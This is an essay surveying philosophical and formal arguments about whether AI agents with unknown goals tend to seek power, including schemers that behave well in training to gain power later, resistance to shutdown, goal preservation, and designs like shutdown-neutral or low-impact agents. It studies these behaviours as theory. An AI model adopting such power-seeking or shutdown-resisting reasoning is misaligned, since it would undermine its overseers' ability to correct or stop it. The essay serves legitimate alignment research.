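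A defender can answer that the vote is a way of reasoning about an agent whose goal we don't know, not a description of a particular agent's psychology. If we have no idea which outcome has the highest value, and twice as many outcomes require staying in operation as require shutting down, it is reasonable to bet that the best outcome requires staying in operation. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. They expect designers to aim for good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

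We know a good deal about Thorstad, however, and may know a good deal about an AI system too. Thorstad objects in the 2024 paper that the theorems take no account of designers. We want to know what happens when people try to build a system with decent goals, but the theorems describe what to expect if nobody exercises any judgement.

The training-compatible goal set gives the defender a partial reply, because even careful designers can't check how a system values states that never came up in training. But lessons from familiar cases carry over to new ones. Thorstad has presumably never met this old lady, yet his upbringing still guides him. The dispute is therefore about how well the lessons of training carry over, and counting the possible goals can't settle that.

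### Does counting goals predict what training produces?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) argues that counting goals predicts nothing. It replies to Joe Carlsmith, who had argued that training might produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well during training so that they can gain power later. Carlsmith reasoned that many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme, whereas only fairly specific goals would make it behave well without scheming, so other things being equal, we should expect schemers. His argument is different from Turner's theorem, but it infers a probability from the number of goals, as Krakovna and Kramar do.

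Belrose and Pope show that the same counting argument fails in a case we can test. Researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible sums. A network that fits those 992 sums could in principle give any of 19,999 answers to each remaining sum. Of all the functions that fit the training data, only a vanishingly small fraction get even half of the new sums right. If counting functions were a reliable guide, the network would fail on nearly every new sum, but in practice networks do learn to add.

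Training finds a good network even though a great many bad ones exist, and the bad ones aren't hard to find. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Some of these were close to the network that ordinary training produced, which scored 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that you should give every possibility the same probability unless you have a reason not to. The results depend on how you divide up the possibilities. If you count the faces of a die, each has a probability of one in six, but if you count every angle at which the die could come to rest, the rule implies that it will nearly always end up balanced on an edge or a corner. Dreamland uses the same weakness by dividing one harmless outcome into a hundred.

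Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a goal in the sense the argument requires. Carlsmith describes a picture in which a system has a "goal slot" whose contents you could replace without changing its ability to plan. They think it more likely that a network learns many habits, each triggered by a certain kind of situation, and that people then describe the whole as having a goal. If so, there is no set of goals for training to pick from, and we would do better to look at the behaviour in the training data.

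One reply is that the comparison with addition benefits from hindsight. Researchers arrived at today's training methods after years of trying to stop networks from memorising, and they kept what worked. In 2006, a standard textbook still used a counting argument to warn about overfitting. Someone who didn't know about the later methods would have been right to worry, and we may still be in that position with AI systems' goals. We can easily test whether a network can add, but it is much harder to test what a system would do with a real chance to escape control.

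The post *counting arguments in ai safety* includes this reservation in the general form of the argument, which holds only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer result. Such a reason need not be very strong to outweigh the figures that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem gives for a small environment. With nine states to return to, 90% of goals favour avoiding shutdown. If training made each goal in the other 10% nine times as likely as each goal in the 90%, the two groups would be equally likely. In the addition example, training produced the rarer result against odds far longer than nine to one.

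Belrose and Pope overreach, though, when they treat good generalisation as a reason to expect good goals. The CoinRun agent generalised well enough to play new levels competently, but it went to the wrong place. A counting argument doesn't explain this error, because training seems to have favoured one simple lesson over another. But the agent still didn't learn the lesson its developers wanted.

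Alexander Turner has become much more cautious about his theorem. He used to defend studying optimal policies by arguing that many training algorithms provably approach one eventually. He later called not listening to a critic on this point a serious error, and came to see the focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment work. A later version of the paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, states in a footnote that it assumes reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote adds that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward only for winning, and sometimes not.

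Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a system that plans with its own utility function, defined over the world as the system represents it. Defining utility this way would also help with Dreamland, since such a system would presumably not represent a hundred ways of counting sheep as a hundred different prizes. He prefers his later theorem with Tadepalli, which he thinks is more likely to apply to real training. But he too has criticised using counting arguments to predict scheming, in a memo prompted by a draft of Belrose and Pope's essay.

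Ngo and colleagues argue that training could favour goals that motivate power-seeking, so the case for expecting trained systems to seek power doesn't have to rest on counting goals. Suppose a system already has far-reaching goals that its developers didn't intend, and it understands that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It then has a reason to behave well during training, and each reward it earns reinforces the goals that led it to do so. If this is right, such goals could become entrenched even if they were rare among all possible goals. But the argument assumes that the system has already acquired those goals and that understanding, and no theorem about rearranged rewards can establish that it would.

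## How far can behaviour be predicted when the goal is unknown?

The theorems from reinforcement learning describe an agent that collects a reward in each state it visits. The philosophers Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Christian Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, have tried to do without that assumption. Each assigns an agent a random utility function and asks what we can still predict about its choices. They reach different conclusions, mainly because they count outcomes differently and disagree about what it means to know nothing about a goal.

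### Drawing Sia's desires

Gallow calls his superintelligent agent Sia. A world is a way the whole of history might go, as far as Sia can tell. Sia's desires are a utility function that gives each world a number. The expected utility of an action $A$ is the average of these numbers, weighted by $P_A(W)$, the probability of world $W$ supposing that Sia performs $A$.

A world includes everything that happens, including what Sia does, so two different actions can never lead to the same world. Sia may care about the difference. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might dislike taking a break to gather resources. Gallow doesn't want to rule out such preferences in advance.

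Gallow then draws the number for each world at random, subject to three conditions. All worlds have the same average utility. A world's utility is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it. The draws are also independent, so you can't infer how much Sia likes one world from how much it likes another. Gallow accepts this picture for the sake of argument, though he thinks it reasonable to suspect that a system trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary.

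It follows that Sia is just as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as $B$ to $A$, whatever the two actions are. This is because every utility function has a mirror image about the average, in which a world 3 units above the average is instead 3 units below. The mirror image is exactly as probable as the original and reverses Sia's preference between $A$ and $B$.

### A bias towards leaving less to chance

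With three or more options, this argument doesn't show that each is equally likely to be the best, because reflection turns the best option into the worst.

Suppose action $A$ leads to one particular world for certain, while $B$ and $C$ each lead to one of four worlds with equal probability. The expected utility of $B$ is an average of four random numbers, and averages tend to fall near the middle. The expected utility of $A$ is a single random number, which is more often extreme. If all the numbers come from the same normal distribution (the bell curve), with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the standard deviation of an action's expected utility is

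$$\sigma\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

The standard deviation is $\sigma$ for $A$ and $\sigma/2$ for $B$ and $C$, so $A$ is the best option about 40% of the time and the worst about 40% of the time. $B$ and $C$ are each the best about 30% of the time.

This bias, the first of three that Gallow finds, makes an action more likely than its rivals but not necessarily likely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people like round numbers, but betting on 500,000,000 would still be unwise. With $n$ options, Sia also picks any given one with a probability of at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25% for three options.

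### Keeping desires and keeping choices

Gallow's other two biases appear when Sia makes several choices in a row. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead it to choose $a$. The three possible outcomes are keeping its desires and getting $a$, keeping them and getting $b$, and changing them and getting $a$. Sia changes its desires only if it likes the third outcome best. If all three utilities come from the same continuous distribution, that happens a third of the time, so Sia keeps its desires two thirds of the time.

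Gallow expects the same mechanism to work in many other decisions, but not all. In one of his counterexamples, Sia wants only to push a left-hand button as often as possible. Pushing it makes Sia want only to push a right-hand button, and pushing that one restores the original desire. Sia can't push the left-hand button even once without letting its desires change.

The bias towards having more choices later is the closest to the theorems about keeping options open. In one game, Sia can either take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes and their utilities are all drawn in the same way, Sia has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day, because nine of the prizes require it. The arithmetic is the same as for an agent with full foresight choosing between nine outcomes and one.

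Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle a series of choices. A "resolute" agent picks a whole policy at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer to deviate. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want later and plans around that. Gallow finds that both are biased towards having more choices, the resolute agent because more policies begin with waiting, and the sophisticated agent because the first prize has to beat the best of all the others.

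### Why resources and self-improvement are not on the list

Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources, improving technology or becoming more intelligent. His simplest example is an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Building a better brain or hoarding energy would only delay the delivery.

Gallow needs a general argument, because one errand can't refute a claim about most goals. He argues that the biases he can derive depend on how predictable an action's results are and on how many choices follow it. Neither is reliably connected with resources or intelligence. For instance, Sia may be unable to foresee what it would choose after improving its own mind, so self-improvement could leave more to chance.

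He makes a similar point about survival. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds and Sia is equally likely to adopt any policy. Sia pulls the trigger in the first round under ten of the eleven policies, so it will probably do so. So a bias towards actions that might lead to more choices is not a bias towards staying alive.

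This example works only because the safe option leaves Sia with nothing further to decide. An agent that stays alive usually has many more choices to make. If the game let Sia keep making choices after taking the safe option, the same bias could favour safety.

### Do similar worlds have similar value?

Gallow posted a draft of the paper online in 2023, and one reader's comment raised a more serious objection. Comparing two complete policies is not the same as comparing two classes of policy. The reader described a world of a thousand numbers, which an agent can adjust over a million steps. The agent can make small edits throughout, or spend its first step improving its technology so that every later edit is ten times as large. Any single sequence that starts by improving technology might be no more likely to be preferred than any single sequence that doesn't. But nearly all the best sequences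 might still start by improving technology, which is the claim of instrumental convergence.

Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions. If better technology leads to more choices, more policies begin with it, but those policies may be less predictable. He didn't know which bias was stronger. The reader then removed both by assuming that every result is certain and that the number of available actions never changes.

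Whether the reader is right depends on Gallow's assumption that utilities are independent. If each complete history's utility is unrelated to every other's, large edits are no better than small ones, and the best history is no more likely to start with better technology than with any other first step.

Suppose instead that similar worlds have similar utilities. Small tools lead to three histories so alike that Sia values them equally, and large tools lead to three histories with unrelated utilities. If you compare one history from each group, either is still equally likely to have the higher utility. But large tools give Sia the best of three random utilities and small tools give it only one, so Sia chooses large tools 75% of the time.

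Several readers doubted, with good reason, that utilities would be independent in practice. A paperclip maximiser values a world with a million paperclips almost exactly as much as a world with a million and one. Most goals that people can describe concern some feature that many worlds share. The independence assumption also assigns unrelated utilities to a hundred ways of counting sheep in Dreamland. Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources is therefore weak evidence that agents whose goals concern shared features would lack one.

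Another reader objected to any talk of random goals, arguing that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is by how often actual training produces each one. That objection applies to both philosophers. Tarsney says he has given no argument for treating the goals of real AI systems as close to random.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. A policy determines the probability of each outcome, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. At any point in the tree, the agent can choose among all the lotteries that its policies could produce from there.

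His random agent maximises expected utility and settles ties at random. Its utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes never makes a utility function more or less probable.
- The distribution excludes no range of utility functions.
- The probability that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

These conditions are weaker than Gallow's because they do not require the utilities to be independent or evenly spread around an average. Tarsney wants to assume only what follows from not knowing the agent's goal.

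He then defines a convergent instrumental goal as a ranking of situations that predicts which one a random agent will choose from any pair. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower-ranked one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. The prediction must hold for every probability distribution that meets the three conditions.

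### Power as a larger set of lotteries

For Tarsney, an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. He makes "larger" precise in four ways.

The simplest case is inclusion, where one situation offers every lottery that another does and at least one more. Suppose an agent can either have outcome 1 for certain or choose between outcomes 1 and 2. Ignoring agents indifferent between the outcomes, half of random agents prefer outcome 2, so they take the choice. The other half can get outcome 1 either way, so they pick a situation at random. In total, 75% pick the situation with the extra option, which gives them more power. Agents are therefore more likely to pick that situation but not certain to, because the extra option is useless to some of them.

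A stricter condition, interiority, holds when one situation extends the other's lotteries in every direction. Suppose one situation makes three outcomes equally likely, and another lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/4 each. The second situation lets the agent make its favourite outcome more likely, whichever that is, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all three outcomes prefers it.

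Such an agent will also run some risk to get there. If it wants only one outcome, its expected utility rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and it will accept up to a one-in-three chance of ending with its worst outcome. If it is equally happy with two of the three outcomes, its expected utility rises only from 2/3 to 3/4, and it will accept a risk of at most one in nine.

Tarsney applies these results to survival. He supposes that a dead agent can no longer affect anything, so only one lottery is available to it. A living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has others available, so survival offers at least as much power as death. Tarsney admits that this is slightly idealised, because doing nothing might not produce the same lottery if, for example, other people would treat an idle agent differently from a dead one.

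Free information works in the same way. The paperclip maker that surveys its two valleys can still dig at random, so it keeps all its old lotteries and may gain new ones. This is closely related to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it.

Resources such as money or energy count as power in the interiority sense only if having more of them helps with every end the agent might have, which Tarsney regards as a considerable idealisation. Most choices open some possibilities and close others, so real options will rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority.

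Tarsney therefore tries looser versions that allow outcomes to swap names, much as Turner and colleagues do when they ask whether one state's options contain a copy of another's. The table lists what he proves about all four.

| Kind of power | What the more powerful situation offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the other's lotteries and at least one more | More likely to choose it |
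| Interiority | The other's lotteries extended in every direction | Certain to choose it |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after renaming outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after renaming outcomes | More likely to choose it |

Permuted inclusion gives the weakest result because the additional lotteries may not attract any more agents. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the first lottery into one of the other two, so going down offers more power. But compared with going up, both lotteries from going down only move probability from outcome 1 to outcome 2. An agent therefore goes down if it prefers outcome 2 and up if it prefers outcome 1, and each preference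 is equally likely.

Permuted interiority avoids this problem. Suppose a fixed situation gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. A flexible situation starts with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but lets the agent add 0.1 to the probability of its favourite outcome by taking 0.05 from each of the others. Agents that want only outcome 1 or only outcome 3 do better in the flexible situation, while an agent that wants only outcome 2 does better in the fixed one. If these are the only agents, two thirds of them choose the flexible situation.

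### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four notions of power leave some pairs of situations unranked. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair and still predict what random agents do. His argument works for three or more outcomes, and three are enough to illustrate it.

The agent has two options, Remove and Boost. Remove lets the agent exclude one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. Boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. The table shows the best expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each option.

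| Agent | Remove | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome except one | 1 | 4/5 |
| Wants only one outcome | 1/2 | 3/5 |

The contented agent chooses Remove, which lets it exclude the one outcome it dislikes. The agent that wants only one outcome chooses Boost. Either kind of utility function could single out any of the three outcomes, so a population made up almost entirely of one kind can still meet all of Tarsney's conditions. A definition of power that ranks Remove higher therefore makes the wrong prediction for a population of agents that each want only one outcome, while one that ranks Boost higher is wrong about contented agents. A definition that ranks the options equally doesn't help either, because each population strongly favours one of them.

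Tarsney mentions a measure of power that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent can give to that set, and averages these probabilities. Remove scores 0.69 and Boost scores 0.65. Remove therefore offers more power by this measure, but agents that want only one outcome would still turn it down.

The choice depends on how much the agent values its middle outcome relative to its best and worst. If the worst has a utility of 0, the best has a utility of 1 and the middle one has a utility of $x$, then Remove is worth $(1+x)/2$ and Boost is worth $3/5 + x/5$, so the agent chooses Remove whenever $x$ is more than 1/3. The value of $x$ is near 1 for a guard who only wants to prevent a fire, because nearly every outcome without a fire will do, and near 0 for a collector who wants one particular painting.

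This also shows how much the result depends on Tarsney's strict standard of ignorance. If the three utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, $x$ is more than 1/3 two thirds of the time, so most agents choose Remove. With normal distributions of the kind Gallow uses, the figure is about 68%. Anyone who assumes this much about an agent's goals can make a prediction here, but the assumption is substantive because it treats guards and collectors as equally common.

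### When near-absolute power is available

Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with this power can get its favourite outcome, so no situation can be better for it, whatever it wants. No agent is likely to have absolute power in practice, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes only gradually as the available probabilities change.

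Suppose we add a third option to Remove and Boost. The agent names an outcome, and the option brings about that outcome with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.025. An agent passes up this option only if $x$ is above about 0.947. If utilities are spread evenly, as before, about 95% of agents take it. If the probability of success is 0.99, 99% do. We can therefore predict the choice while knowing little about the agent's goal, because only an exceptionally contented agent would choose anything else.

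Predictions become less certain when an attempt to gain power can fail. Suppose an agent can choose Remove or try to gain absolute power, and a failed attempt leaves it with its worst outcome. If the attempt has a 90% chance of success, 80% of agents try. If the chance is 60%, only 20% do, and if it is below 50%, none do. Tarsney thinks convergence may be fairly uninformative about AI systems in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything like absolute power and pursuing power carries great risks. It will be more informative if some future systems have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

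### Where the two accounts disagree

Gallow and Tarsney both think there is some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis. Both find that agents with random goals tend to choose situations that offer more choices, but neither thinks this is enough to show that advanced AI would be catastrophic. Gallow calls the thesis "mostly false", while Tarsney thinks it gets something important right.

Part of the disagreement is about whether Tarsney's results are interesting. Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles on the same terms, and we shouldn't expect superintelligent machines to collect candles. Gallow was discussing a different definition from Tarsney's, but Tarsney responds to the worry. He says that his first two propositions, although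 elementary, imply that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power, and that the propositions cover survival and information as special cases.

Tarsney's and Gallow's models differ more deeply in what they count as the same outcome. Tarsney's inclusion condition requires the more powerful situation to offer every lottery that the less powerful one does. No two actions in Gallow's model can meet this condition, because each world includes the action Sia took, so different actions never lead to the same world. If Sia cares whether it is alive and idle or dead, staying alive and doing nothing is no substitute for being dead, and inclusion no longer gives Sia a reason to survive. Likewise, an agent that would rather not know something may not want free information about it.

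Tarsney acknowledges that an agent might intrinsically dislike seeking power. That possibility would rule out absolute convergence, since we could never be certain that an agent lacked such a dislike. But he suggests, without proving it, that if we know nothing about the agent, we should think it no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so the two possibilities might roughly cancel out and leave a weaker tendency to seek power.

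Tarsney's way of counting seems better for goals like making paperclips, which don't depend on how the agent gets its results. Gallow's is safer for systems trained to follow rules about how they act, because such a system might treat seizing a resource and being given it as entirely different outcomes.

### Replies and further work

A separate argument challenges Gallow's most favourable result for Bostrom, the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (Rhyss 2025), argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation assumes that Sia uses its current desires to judge whether to keep or change them. If the paper is right, an agent that doesn't judge the choice this way need not be irrational, and the bias would describe only agents that happen to do so.

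Thorstad takes Gallow to have shown that we cannot predict problematic power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what an agent is like. He adds that a successful argument might also need assumptions about how developers build the system, how well it can learn values and what its training environment is like.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, cite Gallow and Tarsney and say the force of convergence arguments is still being investigated. They propose assuming more about the environment instead of the agent. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. Under such hostile conditions, a desire for power or survival would be more likely to lead to catastrophe.

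The same arithmetic shows why the environment could matter so much. When the alternative was Remove, only 20% of agents would attempt to gain absolute power with a 60% chance of success. If the alternative instead leaves all three outcomes equally likely and gives the agent no influence over them, it is worth only $(1+x)/3$, and 80% of the same agents make the attempt.

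## Which goals escape convergence?

Some goals can make an agent seek less power, even though a hostile environment can make more agents seek it. Most arguments for convergence assume that an agent cares about results, not how it gets them, that it can always use more of whatever helps, and that it would rather continue than stop. They also assume that it can rank any two outcomes, that it judges the future by its current goal, and that nobody else reacts to that goal. Without any one of these assumptions, some agents escape convergence, though usually on only part of Bostrom's list.

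### Goals about the means

An agent that wants to make paperclips without superconductors will use some other cable. Suppose copper loses a tenth of the energy it carries and a superconductor loses none. The agent must then generate about 11% more energy to deliver the same amount to its factory, so ruling out superconductors, a narrow means, gives it a slightly stronger reason to pursue energy, a broad one.

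Treating the oak tree as precious has a similar effect. You won't cut it down, but you now have reasons to stay alive so you can water it, to save money for a tree surgeon and to watch in case the neighbour tries to cut it down.

Adding such exceptions one at a time may not remove every dangerous plan. Once the designer rules out the agent's preferred plan, the agent may switch to the most similar plan that the designer forgot to rule out. Arbital calls this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. For example, an agent whose utility function rewards having an off switch may keep its own switch and build successors without one. A ban on acquiring any resources would be harder to get round, but an agent that obeyed it would barely be able to make paperclips.

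### Goals that run out

Russell's coffee robot needs to survive only until it delivers the coffee. If that takes ten minutes, the robot has no reason to acquire a mine or make itself smarter, because neither would help in time. A deadline therefore rules out slow means first and leaves the quick ones. For those ten minutes, the robot still has as much reason as any other agent to stop people from unplugging it.

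To escape convergence, a goal also has to end when its task does. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Suppose success is worth 1, the chance of an unnoticed mistake is 1%, and each check divides that chance by ten. The first check adds 0.009 to the agent's expected utility and the second adds 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so if the agent loses nothing by checking, it keeps checking and keeps gathering resources for more checks. The goal of keeping a button pressed is unbounded for the same reason, although it looks bounded.

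A small cost changes this completely. If each check costs the agent 0.0001, it stops after two.

Low-impact agents have such a cost built in. Their utility function subtracts a penalty for side effects:

$$U = T - \lambda I$$

Here $T$ measures how well the agent has done its task, $I$ measures its effect on everything else, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that effect counts. According to Arbital, such an agent would acquire only the minimum it needs, provided a bounded effort within a bounded region of space and time can also satisfy its goal.

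Both conditions matter. If every paperclip adds 1 to $T$ and 0.3 to the penalty, an agent that wants as many as possible gains a net 0.7 from each and never has a reason to stop. The agent that wants only 32 stops soon after making them because further checks gain it almost nothing.

The hard part is defining $I$. A penalty on every difference between the world now and the world later would also cover changes that other people make. The agent could reduce the penalty by preventing those changes, which would take more power. A penalty on differences from what would have happened without the agent avoids this problem, but someone then has to specify how to work out what that is.

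### Goals that favour stopping

Other agents would rather shut down than carry on. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design that Martin and colleagues published in 2016, in which every state has a negative reward except shutdown, where the reward is zero. If each step brings a reward of −1 and the discount rate is 0.9, carrying on forever is worth −10. The agent therefore shuts down at the first opportunity, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

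The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson have proposed building AI systems whose final goal is to be shut down. One attraction is that if such a system learned to break out of its controls, it would have a reason to use that ability to shut itself down, which people would notice.

To get any work out of a system whose goal is to be shut down, people would have to make shutdown the reward for finishing a task. Much of the convergence then returns, because the system needs energy, information and working parts until it has finished. It also has a reason to get itself shut down sooner by other means, such as frightening people into pressing the switch. If the goal is only to be off for a moment, turning the system off achieves it, but a system with the goal of staying off forever may first try to make sure that nobody can turn it on again.

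### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's proof that this is difficult. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that someone presses it, or make it more likely.

Suppose staying on is worth 10 to the agent and being shut down is worth 4. If the agent leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, so the agent's expected utility is 7. If the agent can lower that chance to 10%, its expected utility rises to 9.4, so it interferes. If the values are reversed, the agent does best by making a press more likely. Thornley proves that, given some assumptions about rational choice, any agent that prefers one outcome to the other will interfere one way or the other. He also assumes that the agent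 cares only about the results of interfering, not about interfering itself.

Thorstad objects that this describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. A shutdown request is evidence that continuing may end badly, and an agent that cares about outcomes could stop in response. This helps only if the agent's idea of a bad outcome is close enough to ours. A paperclip maximiser would learn from the request that people disliked its plans, but that would give it no reason to change them.

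Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins to nine if both runs last an hour, but it has no preference between an hour with nine coins and a day with ten.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. Suppose you can't decide between a job in Lisbon and a job in Oslo. If you were indifferent, an extra £10 a month from Oslo would settle the matter, but if you have no preference, you may still be undecided. Likewise, an agent that was merely indifferent between a short run and a long one would resist shutdown to gain one more coin.

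Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) have trained agents to behave in this way, as Thorstad reports. The agents move around a small grid, collecting coins for a limited number of steps, and can make the run longer by stepping on a button. Cullen and colleagues score each agent on how evenly it spreads its choices over the possible run lengths $l$:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_l P(l)\,\log_2 P(l)$$

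When a run can have two lengths, an agent that makes each equally likely scores 1, and one that chooses the longer run nine times in ten scores 0.47. A separate usefulness score compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad argues that this kind of training greatly reduces what an agent achieves. Suppose a short run offers at most one coin and a long run at most ten. A neutral agent collects 5.5 coins on average, while an agent that always lengthens the run collects ten. Both get the highest possible score for usefulness, because each collects everything available in the time it has. If the long run offers 1,000 coins, the averages are 500.5 and 1,000, and Thorstad points out that the number of lost coins can grow without limit. With two equally likely lengths, though,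 the neutral agent never loses more than half of the coins it could have collected. With ten lengths, it could lose nine tenths.

Thorstad says that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. The loss might also be smaller in practice, because people who want the agent to run longer can keep it switched on themselves.

Gaps of this kind remove the agent's reason to prolong its own operation, so it would have little objection to being switched off. But they leave most of the other convergent goals in place. In a run of any given length, the agent still prefers more coins, so it has the usual reasons to gather resources and information and to remove obstacles, and it might take somebody else's coins.

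### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Omohundro's chess robot refuses to learn to value checkers because it judges the change by its current goal. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require this refusal. They mean only means-rationality, which is choosing suitable means to your ends.

Their example is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. She never fails at a goal she has, because she had not failed at this one before giving it up, and she no longer has it when she turns down the cake.

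A similar idea appears in a long-running dispute about rationality. Suppose you intend an end and believe it requires a certain means, but don't intend to take that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a wide-scope view, on which you can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end or abandoning the belief. Critics object that this view treats the three options as equally good.

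In one example, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will stop wanting the wall blue and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press the button. Southan, Ward and Semler don't think she is irrational, because she no longer wants the wall blue when it is left unfinished. In the most direct reply, a critic commenting under Rhyss's post argued that people are irrational when they fail to take the necessary means to their goal, not when they fail to reach it. On the first day Marian wants a blue wall, and keeping that goal is one of the means to it.

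Whether Southan or the critic is right seems to depend on the kind of goal. Southan's argument works for goals you hold only on condition that you will still want them later. If you want dinner tomorrow because you expect to be hungry, and then learn that you won't be, you lose nothing by skipping it. The critic's argument works for goals you hold whether or not you will still care about them. Most parents want their children to be safe next year even if they themselves have stopped caring by then, so such a parent would have a reason to refuse a pill that removed the concern.

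Another participant put the difference into symbols. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ the agent's present way of valuing states, and $V_t$ whatever way it will have at time $t$. The agent could maximise either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

An agent that maximises the sum on the left protects its goal, as the chess robot does, unless a change would serve that goal better. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* adds that the agent must be intelligent enough to foresee which actions would alter its utility function.

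An agent that maximises the sum on the right has a reason to give itself the goals that are easiest to satisfy. Marian, for example, could adopt the goal of leaving the wall exactly as it is. Southan says his argument assumes neither kind of agent. In his view, abandoning a goal only avoids a failure and need not satisfy anything.

He also concedes that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and is usually rational. He claims only that giving it up isn't irrational, and doesn't predict what an agent will do. He allows that AI systems may protect their goals for other reasons, such as caring about things the way humans do. Seth Herd, another participant, doubted that something an agent can drop so easily should count as a goal.

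Even if the argument succeeds, much of instrumental convergence remains. An agent that switches from making paperclips to making stamps needs energy throughout. But the argument may also apply to survival, because an agent that lets someone destroy it has no goals afterwards, and so never fails at a goal it has. If it does apply, then either goal preservation and survival both come off Bostrom's list, or we have reason to suspect that the argument proves too much.

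### When others respond to the goal

An agent can also serve its current goal by changing it. Suppose a paperclip maker is offered a trade in which its partner has to deliver first. It gains 500 paperclips if it then keeps its side of the deal, and 800 if it cheats. A partner that can inspect its goals will see that it would cheat and refuse to trade, leaving it with nothing. If the paperclip maker first makes keeping its promises a final goal, and lets the partner check, it gets the 500. Bostrom suggests that agents could enforce deals with each other by changing their goals openly.

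Others may also want an agent to have certain goals, which gives it a reason to change its goals to please or defy them. Similar considerations can count against other items on Bostrom's list. For example, a world government that feared it might fall apart could decide not to develop a technology that would help rebels, however useful it was otherwise.

Some of the exceptions Bostrom lists don't involve anyone else. An agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also delete part of its utility function if storing that part would lose more utility than the part is likely to add. If a rule about eclipses would improve one decision in a million by 100 units of utility, it adds an average of 0.0001 units per decision, so the agent has a reason to delete the rule if storing it loses more than that. Bostrom's human example is someone who doesn't care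 much about children but decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

These exceptions apply mainly to goal preservation. The paperclip maker changes its goal to get more paperclips, and afterwards it needs energy as much as before. But it now keeps its promises even when cheating would get it more paperclips.

### Does someone have to build the exceptions deliberately?

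Yudkowsky claims in Arbital that someone would have to design exceptions to convergence deliberately. His claim depends on counting goals as short programs, most of which, he says, would not combine a bounded task with a penalty for side effects. An engineer who tries to build in both and fails will therefore end up with an agent that seeks resources.

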